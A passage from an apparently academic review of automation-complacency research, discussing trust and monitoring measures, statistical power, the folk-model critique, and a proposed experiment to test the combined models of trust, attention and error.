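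Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, argued that the questionnaire was out of date. Some items mentioned obsolete technology such as video recorders, and it asked about trust although researchers had come to define complacency as poor monitoring. They wrote ten new items and gave them to 475 people online. The answers formed two nearly independent scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about whether automation is worth watching while it runs.

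Respondents also said how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when very busy. The table shows how each measure correlated with general propensity to trust machines and with this intended monitoring.

| Measure | Propensity to trust | Intended monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 questionnaire | .54 | −.08 |
| New workload scale | .56 | −.07 |
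| New monitoring scale | .16 | −.38 |
| Propensity to trust | – | −.15 |

The two measures most closely related to trust hardly predicted how much people expected to monitor, and the scale that did predict it had little to do with trust. (The −.42 that the abstract reports as its correlation is a regression weight.) People can evidently like and trust machines and still think it important to monitor them.

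The monitoring scale's success is less impressive than it looks, because someone who has just agreed that constant monitoring "is a waste of time" will probably say a moment later that they would not monitor constantly. Its success may also reveal little about behaviour, since nobody in the study monitored anything. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against eye movements and how well people detect real failures, and suggest that people may be more vigilant when the stakes are real.

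### How strong a correlation the models predict

These weak correlations do not refute the combined models, because a chain of causes can produce a very small correlation between its ends. Suppose that people who trust more look less, with a correlation of −.3, close to Patton's average. Suppose also that people who look more catch more failures, with a correlation of .5. If trust affects failure detection only through looking, the expected correlation between trust and detection is the product of the two:

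−.3 × .5 = −.15

Detecting a correlation this small requires a large sample. The table shows roughly how many participants a study needs for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result if the correlation exists.

| Relationship | Assumed correlation | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Looking and catching failures | .5 | 30 |
| Trust and looking | −.3 | 85 |
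| Trust and catching failures | −.15 | 347 |

With 73 people, the number in the near-perfect automation study, a correlation of −.15 would reach significance only about one time in four. These figures assume that trust and detection are measured without error. If random error made up 20% of the variation in trust ratings and 30% of the variation in detection scores, the observed correlation would shrink to about −.11, and the study would need about 620 people. Most experiments on automation failures have had fewer than 100, so we should expect many of them to find no significant link between trust and missed failures even if the models are right.

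The same reasoning applies to reliance. In Lee and See's framework, trust affects reliance only through the intention to rely. If trust correlated .4 with intention, and intention correlated .4 with reliance, the correlation between trust and reliance would be .16, almost exactly Patton's average.

Two studies could also disagree about whether trust affects monitoring because their questionnaires measured different kinds of trust. Kohn and colleagues found more than 30 ways of measuring trust in automation, and these do not all measure the same thing. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found two separate constructs behind responses to trust questionnaires.

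The calculation shows only that a weak correlation does not disprove the models. It is not evidence that trust has any effect, since a common cause could also produce a correlation of −.15. If the true correlation is that small, an employer who used trust ratings to identify complacent operators would do little better than chance.

### Changing trust while reliability stays the same

An experimenter could test whether trust affects monitoring and reliance by changing how much people trust an aid without changing the aid. One group might hear good reports of it and another bad reports, before both used the same aid with the same failures in the same order. The aid's performance could not explain any difference in monitoring or reliance between the groups. If, in a large enough sample, the reports clearly changed trust ratings but not behaviour, the result would count against both models.

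The sample would have to be very large, because finding no difference in a smaller experiment would be only weak evidence that trust doesn't affect looking. Suppose the reports made one group more trusting than the other by one standard deviation, which would be a strong effect. If the correlation of −.3 between trust and looking is entirely causal, the more trusting group should look less by 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting that difference would take about 175 people per group, or about 700 per group if the reports separated the groups by only half as much.

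The few existing results of this kind support the models. Patton cites an experiment by Bowden and colleagues that changed perceived reliability without changing actual reliability, and both trust and reliance moved in the expected direction. In the warning study that Lee and See describe, gossip about the false-alarm rate changed how quickly people responded. But people who hear that an aid is reliable may use it more just because they believe what they heard. Gao and Lee could predict control choices almost as well from beliefs alone, so these experiments do not show that the attitude of trust has any effect beyond that of the belief.

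To separate trust from perceived accuracy, an experimenter would have to change how people feel about an aid without changing how accurate they think it is, perhaps by giving it a warmer voice or a more polished display. The experimenter would need to ask participants for both a trust rating and an accuracy estimate, in case the change affected both. Changing only how the aid is described may have too little effect. Sato, Chancey and Yamani told some participants that their signalling system was automation and others that it was autonomous, and trust rose and looking declined in both groups alike.

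The order in which trust and looking change could also help show which causes the other. If overtrust causes inattention, a person's trust should rise before they start looking less. If people first look less because they are busy, and then trust the automation more because they notice fewer of its failures, looking should decline before trust rises. An experimenter could test this by recording gaze throughout and asking for a trust rating every few minutes, although the questions might remind people to check the automation. The experimenter could also vary the workload from other tasks. If a heavier workload reduced looking immediately and trust rose only after an unnoticed failure, inattention would have caused the rise in trust in that case, though trust might still affect looking later.

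## What would refute the combined models, and whether breadth costs testability

The combined models predict a weak correlation between trust and missed failures, so finding one cannot refute them. Many of their other predictions make poor tests because simpler explanations share them. For example, if people miss more faults when they are busy, the result supports Parasuraman and Manzey's model no more than it supports the idea that attention is limited. More useful predictions depend on how the models connect attention, trust and effort, and differ from what at least one of these mechanisms would predict by itself.

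### Five predictions and what would contradict them

The prediction below about all-or-nothing reliance comes from Lee and See's feedback loop, and the others come from Parasuraman and Manzey's diagram. In the table, "attention" refers only to the claim that other tasks compete for limited attention, "trust" to the claim that people rely on what they trust, and "effort" to the claim that people skip checks to save work.

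| Prediction of the combined model | Result that would contradict it | What one mechanism alone would predict | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation's properties affect errors only by changing what people take in | Two aids lead to different error rates although people take in the same readings | Attention: properties matter only if they change the workload. Trust: people may also dismiss readings that contradict a reliable aid. Effort: properties matter if they change what a check costs or saves | Undecided, because few experiments measured what people took in |
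| Complacency potential matters mainly when people are busy | People with high and low potential differ just as much when they have nothing else to do | Attention: busy people neglect the automation whatever their potential. Trust: trusting people check less at any workload. Effort: people skip checks even when idle | Strong for workload, weak for its interaction with complacency potential |
| Uneventful use makes people careless, and a failure they notice makes them careful | Checking stays level through a long run of success, or does not increase after a noticed failure | Attention: no change unless the workload changes. Trust: checking falls as trust rises, and the reverse. Effort: checking settles once people know the failure rate | Fairly good for failure, weak for success |
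| People lose track of the situation before any failure reveals it | While the automation is working, people who check little know the readings as well as people who check a lot | Attention: the same prediction. Trust: people may know the readings and still follow the aid. Effort: people lose track only of readings that are costly to check | Little direct evidence, because the Berlin researchers asked about readings only after a wrong diagnosis |
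| Small early differences in trust grow until people use the automation almost always or almost never | Operators who start slightly apart end up relying on it partially and to a similar degree | Attention: reliance follows workload. Trust without feedback: small differences stay small. Effort: people stay in one mode because switching is a nuisance | Good for all-or-nothing use, but its link to early trust is unproven |

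Testing the prediction about awareness can more easily provide evidence against Parasuraman and Manzey's model than for it. People who seldom check the cabin pressure should not know what it is, whatever made them stop checking, so this finding would support a pure attention account equally well. But if they could report the pressure as accurately as people who checked constantly, they would have to be getting the information in some way that the diagram leaves out. An experimenter could test this by pausing the simulation unexpectedly, while the automation is working correctly, and asking for the readings.

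The prediction about workload is hard to test when people with nothing else to do catch nearly every failure, as they did in the 1993 cockpit experiment, because that leaves almost no room for differences between them. Suppose that high complacency potential cuts a person's odds of catching a failure by two-thirds, whatever the workload. If people with low potential catch 98% of failures when idle and 60% when busy, people with high potential will catch 94% and 33%. The gap is 4 percentage points when they are idle and 27 when they are busy, so complacency potential seems to matter mainly under load, even though its effect on the odds is the same. A fair test needs faults that even idle people often miss.

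The prediction about reliance is more useful because it depends on what operators can see. Suppose two operators follow the simple rule in which trust moves a fifth of the way towards each result. They start with trust of 0.62 and 0.58, each uses the automation only when their trust is above 0.60, and the automation works perfectly ten times in a row. If they see its results only when they use it, the first operator's trust rises to 0.96 while the second's stays at 0.58. If they also see its results when they don't use it, their trust rises to 0.96 and 0.95. Early differences should therefore last when people have to use a system to judge it, and fade when they can watch it without using it. A habit of sticking with one mode would not by itself produce this contrast.

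### The charge that complacency is a folk model

None of these tests would work if researchers used the error itself as evidence of its cause. If an investigator says a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed it, no accident could contradict the explanation.

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that human factors researchers too readily adopt folk models, which are everyday explanations presented as science. Complacency was their main example. In their view, such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. It is immune to refutation, and people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. They recommended studying how people perform and putting less weight on inferred states of mind. SKYbrary, an aviation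 safety website, reports that critics similarly say using the word "complacency" contributes to "an illusion of understanding" of what causes risks.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to both Dekker and Hollnagel and an earlier paper by Dekker and Woods (2002) in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. The earlier paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, was mainly about how to divide work between people and machines. "MABA-MABA" refers to lists of what men are better at and what machines are better at. Dekker and Woods objected that designers cannot give machines the tasks on their list and leave the rest of the job unchanged, because automation forces people to adapt their skills and routines.

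That objection does apply to complacency, because Parasuraman and Manzey treat the level of automation as one of its causes. To test this, an experimenter compares people whose aids are more automated with people whose aids are less automated. If the two groups also have different jobs because of their aids, as in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, a difference in checking may come from the job rather than the level of automation.

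In their reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the three constructs in their title. A construct is an idea, such as trust, that researchers cannot observe directly and so measure through behaviour, bodily responses or people's own reports. They described a large body of experiments on the three, argued that each is distinct from how well people perform, and complained that critics had caricatured their framework for designing automation as "abracadabra". They also rejected the charge about refutation, arguing that a construct such as workload is not a statement of fact, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is false. We can ask this only about a claim that uses the construct, such as the claim that a higher workload makes people miss more failures.

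This is a reasonable defence of trust and workload, which researchers can measure in people who make no errors. But complacency, the example Dekker and Hollnagel had chosen, was not one of the three constructs. It needed a defence more than those three did, because the early experimenters had measured it by counting missed failures.

Measuring verification separately from error provides much of that defence. In AutoCAMS, a person's score for checking does not depend on whether the aid's diagnosis or the person's repair is right. The score breaks complacency down into something smaller and measurable, as Dekker and Hollnagel had asked. It also makes it possible to refute the claim that poor checking causes errors. The simplest version of that claim failed in the comparison of three aids, where people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as people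 who rejected it.

This result does not refute Parasuraman and Manzey's model, because the model also covers people who look without seeing. That explanation is as circular as the investigator's reasoning if the error is the researchers' only evidence that people looked without seeing. It has independent support if those people also cannot report the reading when asked, or if they spend no longer looking at it than at readings that agree with the aid. The Berlin researchers found both signs in small samples, which largely answers the charge of circularity for checking behaviour.

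The criticism still applies to complacency potential, the tendency that is supposed to explain why people check too little. Researchers have no good way to measure it in advance, because existing questionnaires do not reliably predict how people monitor. If the evidence for a nurse's high complacency potential is that the nurse skips checks, the term adds nothing to that observation.

Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about overstretching is strongest outside the laboratory. An accident investigator has no log of what a crew took in, and often no agreed list of what they should have looked at. The crew in the Detroit accident did not use the taxi checklist. An explanation based on complacency about the warning system requires that they would have used it if they had trusted that system less, and we cannot tell this from the omission alone.

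### How the models can accommodate awkward results

Parasuraman and Manzey's diagram would be hard to refute even with good measurements, because its arrows show the direction of each effect but not its size. The arrow from reliability to complacency potential fits an experiment in which higher reliability cuts checking from 90% of readings to 30%, but also one in which it cuts checking only to 89%. An experiment of ordinary size could not detect the smaller drop, so a defender can blame almost any null result on too few participants. Only a clear increase in checking would contradict the arrow. Few rival explanations predict such an increase, so a test is unlikely to refute the arrow.

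The diagram also includes many moderators, which are conditions that strengthen or weaken an effect. Five of them are workload, fatigue, motivation, the person's liking for technology, and the consistency of the automation. If each is either high or low, these five alone make 32 combinations, and a surprising result in one provides little evidence about the other 31.

In the Berlin study of tired students, for example, fatigue should have made neglect more likely, but the students checked more carefully. The researchers suggested that they had made an extra effort. Since the model also includes motivation among its temporary states, it is equally compatible with careful and careless checking at night. The researchers' explanation may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A real test would require specifying beforehand when tired people will compensate and when they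 won't.

Parasuraman and Manzey's exclusions allow another defense of their model. Suppose a more persuasive aid caused more errors among people who had taken in the same readings. A critic could say this refutes the prediction that the automation's properties affect errors only through attention. A defender could reply that the extra errors came from discounting, which the model excludes. But if the model covers only errors caused by inattention, the prediction is true by definition and no experiment can test it.

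In the Berlin experiment with 88 participants, six of the eleven errors came from skipping a necessary reading, four apparently from looking without seeing, and one from discounting. Eleven errors can be divided among three causes in 78 ways, and a model that allows all three causes without specifying how common each one is would fit any of them.

Suppose the researchers had predicted in advance that discounting would cause no more than two of the eleven errors. Only 33 of the 78 divisions would have fitted. If they had also predicted that skipped readings would cause more than half, only 15 would have fitted, and the actual result is one of them. That would have been a modest success. (The 78 divisions are not equally likely, so these numbers show how much a prediction rules out rather than its probability of succeeding by luck.)

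The same bold prediction would have failed in another experiment from the same laboratory. Skipped readings accounted for about 80% of the wrong acceptances in Bahner and colleagues' experiment and 55% in the experiment with 88 participants, but only 39% in the comparison of three aids. A model that allows any division of wrong acceptances between skipped readings and other causes fits all three figures without explaining them. A better model would predict the percentage from something the experimenter controls, such as how long each check takes. For instance, people might skip slow checks but do quick, familiar ones without paying attention.

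### Two meanings of trust

Competing definitions of trust weaken the tests of both combined models. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's widely cited 1995 definition treats it as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) show that the two can conflict by describing a driver who claims to trust a navigation system's rush-hour routes but still takes the usual road.

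Under Lee and See's definition, this driver trusts the system without relying on it, which is slight evidence against the idea that trust guides reliance. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, the driver never trusted the system, so the lack of reliance fits that idea. Researchers who chose between the definitions after seeing the data could make almost any behaviour fit it.

Wisniewski and colleagues propose keeping both ideas under different names. In their model, people weigh a system's perceived trustworthiness (the attitude) against perceived risk, which covers everything else they might gain or lose, including what they expect from their own skill. They then make a yes-or-no decision to trust the system (the intention). A driver might therefore judge a navigation system quite accurately and still follow it when they shouldn't, because they underestimate their own knowledge of the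 roads.

This clears up the terminology, but it does not make the theory much easier to refute. Wisniewski and colleagues recommend measuring the decision to trust by whether people use the system, after controlling for outside obstacles such as workload. In a study that did so, the decision could not explain people's use of the system, because their use would be the only evidence of the decision. Perceived trustworthiness could explain their use if researchers measured it separately. However, Wisniewski and colleagues warn that questionnaires may miss small changes in perception that are enough to change a decision. This is plausible, but it gives defenders of the theory a ready explanation whenever people's answers do not match their behaviour.

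### What a good fit proves

Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler described the general problem in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000). They criticised a common practice in psychology, in which researchers adjust a quantitative theory's settings until it matches their data and then present the match as support. They argued that a match means little unless readers also know which results the theory could not have matched, whether the data are precise enough to rule those results out, and whether any of those results were plausible. A theory that could have matched every plausible result gains no support from matching the one that occurred.

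Parasuraman and Manzey's diagram has no numerical settings to adjust, but researchers have a similar freedom when they decide afterwards which moderator was important. The Berlin data are also too imprecise to rule out much. Six of eleven errors were due to skipped readings, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 79%. A prediction of either a third or three-quarters would have passed the test.

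Exact equations do not solve the problem on their own. Gao and Lee's model fitted almost as well without the inertia of trust, so its good fit is hardly evidence that trust has inertia. Without a switching threshold, the model lost nearly all of its fit. This result is far more informative, because it shows that the other parts of the model could not have produced the same behaviour. Removing one part at a time is therefore a better guide than overall fit to what the data support.

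### In defence of a loose framework

Parasuraman and Manzey might fairly object that this holds their model to the wrong standard. They called it a "heuristic framework", meaning a guide to what researchers should measure and how the measurements might be related. Such a framework can give researchers who would otherwise record only errors a reason to log clicks, track eye movements and ask people what they remember, so that they can distinguish a reading people skipped from one they saw but did not take in. This can make the framework valuable even if no single experiment could refute it.

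Frameworks can also lead to exact models, which can then provide evidence against them. Gao and Lee had to turn Lee and See's diagram into equations before they could discover how little the inertia of trust mattered. That finding counts against one natural reading of the diagram.

But a framework that gets credit when an exact version succeeds should also lose some when one fails. Otherwise, researchers can keep replacing the equations and never question the diagram. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted theories to predict performance and to yield design recommendations that researchers can test. The 2010 model implies, for example, that letting operators experience failures in training will make them less complacent about an aid. Bahner and colleagues' training with missed alarms made people more careful about only one function of the aid, so the reasonable response is to give each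 function its own complacency potential in the diagram. The revised model would make a riskier prediction, that experience with one kind of failure will not make people more careful about another.

### Coverage and precision

The computational models with the widest coverage tend to make the least exact predictions. Schrills and Franke's control loop could describe almost any partnership between a person and an AI system, but it makes no numerical predictions. Gao and Lee's equations and Farrell and Lewandowsky's network are intermediate in both coverage and exactness, since each covers one kind of behaviour over a whole session.

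The race model covers the least, since it describes single quick decisions, but it is the easiest to refute because excitation and inhibition imply different response times. Jeevanandam and Jain's driving model is also precise enough to refute, and its predictions for two drivers were worse than chance.

Breadth makes a theory less testable when each new behaviour comes with its own adjustable parameter, because that parameter can be adjusted to fit whatever researchers find. If the same parameter has to explain several behaviours, breadth makes the theory easier to refute, because a value that fits one behaviour may be wrong for another.

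For example, suppose a single quantity determined both people's trust ratings and how much they checked. After a failure, trust would drop and checking would increase. Once trust returned to its old level, checking would have to fall back to its old level too. In the Berlin experiment, trust recovered without any such drop in checking, which would have refuted this theory. A theory with separate quantities for trust and checking is consistent with the result, but it doesn't predict how one will change with the other.

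Parasuraman and Manzey's diagram is closer to the second kind of theory because it leaves trust out, but their written explanation is bolder. So the breadth of the combined models has made them harder to test so far, mainly because their connections are so loose. A model that covered trust, looking and errors with a few shared quantities would be broader than the race model and easier to refute than the diagram.

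### An experiment that a combined model could fail

Researchers could test the central claim without a complete computational model. The claim is that trust leads people to accept wrong advice by reducing how much contrary evidence they take in. If so, trust should make little difference to whether people accept wrong advice once they have been made to take in that evidence.

The experiment would need about 400 people who had learned to diagnose faults in AutoCAMS by hand. Before the session, half would hear good reports of the aid from earlier users and half would hear bad ones. Everyone would then use the same aid while doing the usual other tasks. The aid would give ten correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Participants would rate their trust in the aid after hearing the reports and again before the last diagnosis, to show whether the reports had affected their trust.

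Half the people in each group would check the diagnoses as they pleased. The other half would have to open every necessary reading and correctly classify it as low, normal or high before they could accept or reject the diagnosis. They would do this for all eleven diagnoses, so the added step would not reveal that the last one was wrong.

A combined model in which trust works through attention predicts that the reports will have an effect only when people can check as they please. If trust instead leads people to discount evidence, the reports should have an effect in both conditions. If workload alone determines how much people check, the reports should have no effect in either.

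The researchers would have to commit to numbers before they started. In the comparison of three aids, 43% of people accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas only one in 14 people working by hand got that fault wrong. Suppose that 50% of those who heard good reports and 30% of those who heard bad ones accept the wrong diagnosis when they check freely. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would have about an 83% chance of detecting this difference. Compulsory reading should then bring both rates down towards the 7% among people working by hand. Since even Parasuraman and Manzey accept that some discounting occurs, the researchers could allow a rate of up to 15%.

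The most revealing group would be the 100 people who heard good reports and had to classify the readings. The model would fail if 23 or more of them accepted the wrong diagnosis. The chance of that would be about 2% if the true rate were 15%, and about 95% if it were 30%. A pilot study would have to confirm that free checking produces enough errors for a meaningful comparison.

Passing this test would support the model less than failing would undermine it. Having to classify every reading might make people more suspicious of the aid, so they would make fewer errors for a reason unrelated to the model. A pass would also fit the idea that people check only as much as is worthwhile, because good reports could persuade them that failures are too rare to be worth looking for. Telling everyone the true failure rate would help separate this explanation from the effect of trust, but it might also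 stop the reports from changing trust at all.

A failure would be hard to explain away. Defenders could not attribute the errors to discounting outside the model's scope, because the researchers would have agreed in advance how much discounting to allow. They also could not argue that people had looked at the contradictory readings without seeing them, because everyone who accepted the wrong diagnosis would have classified those readings correctly.
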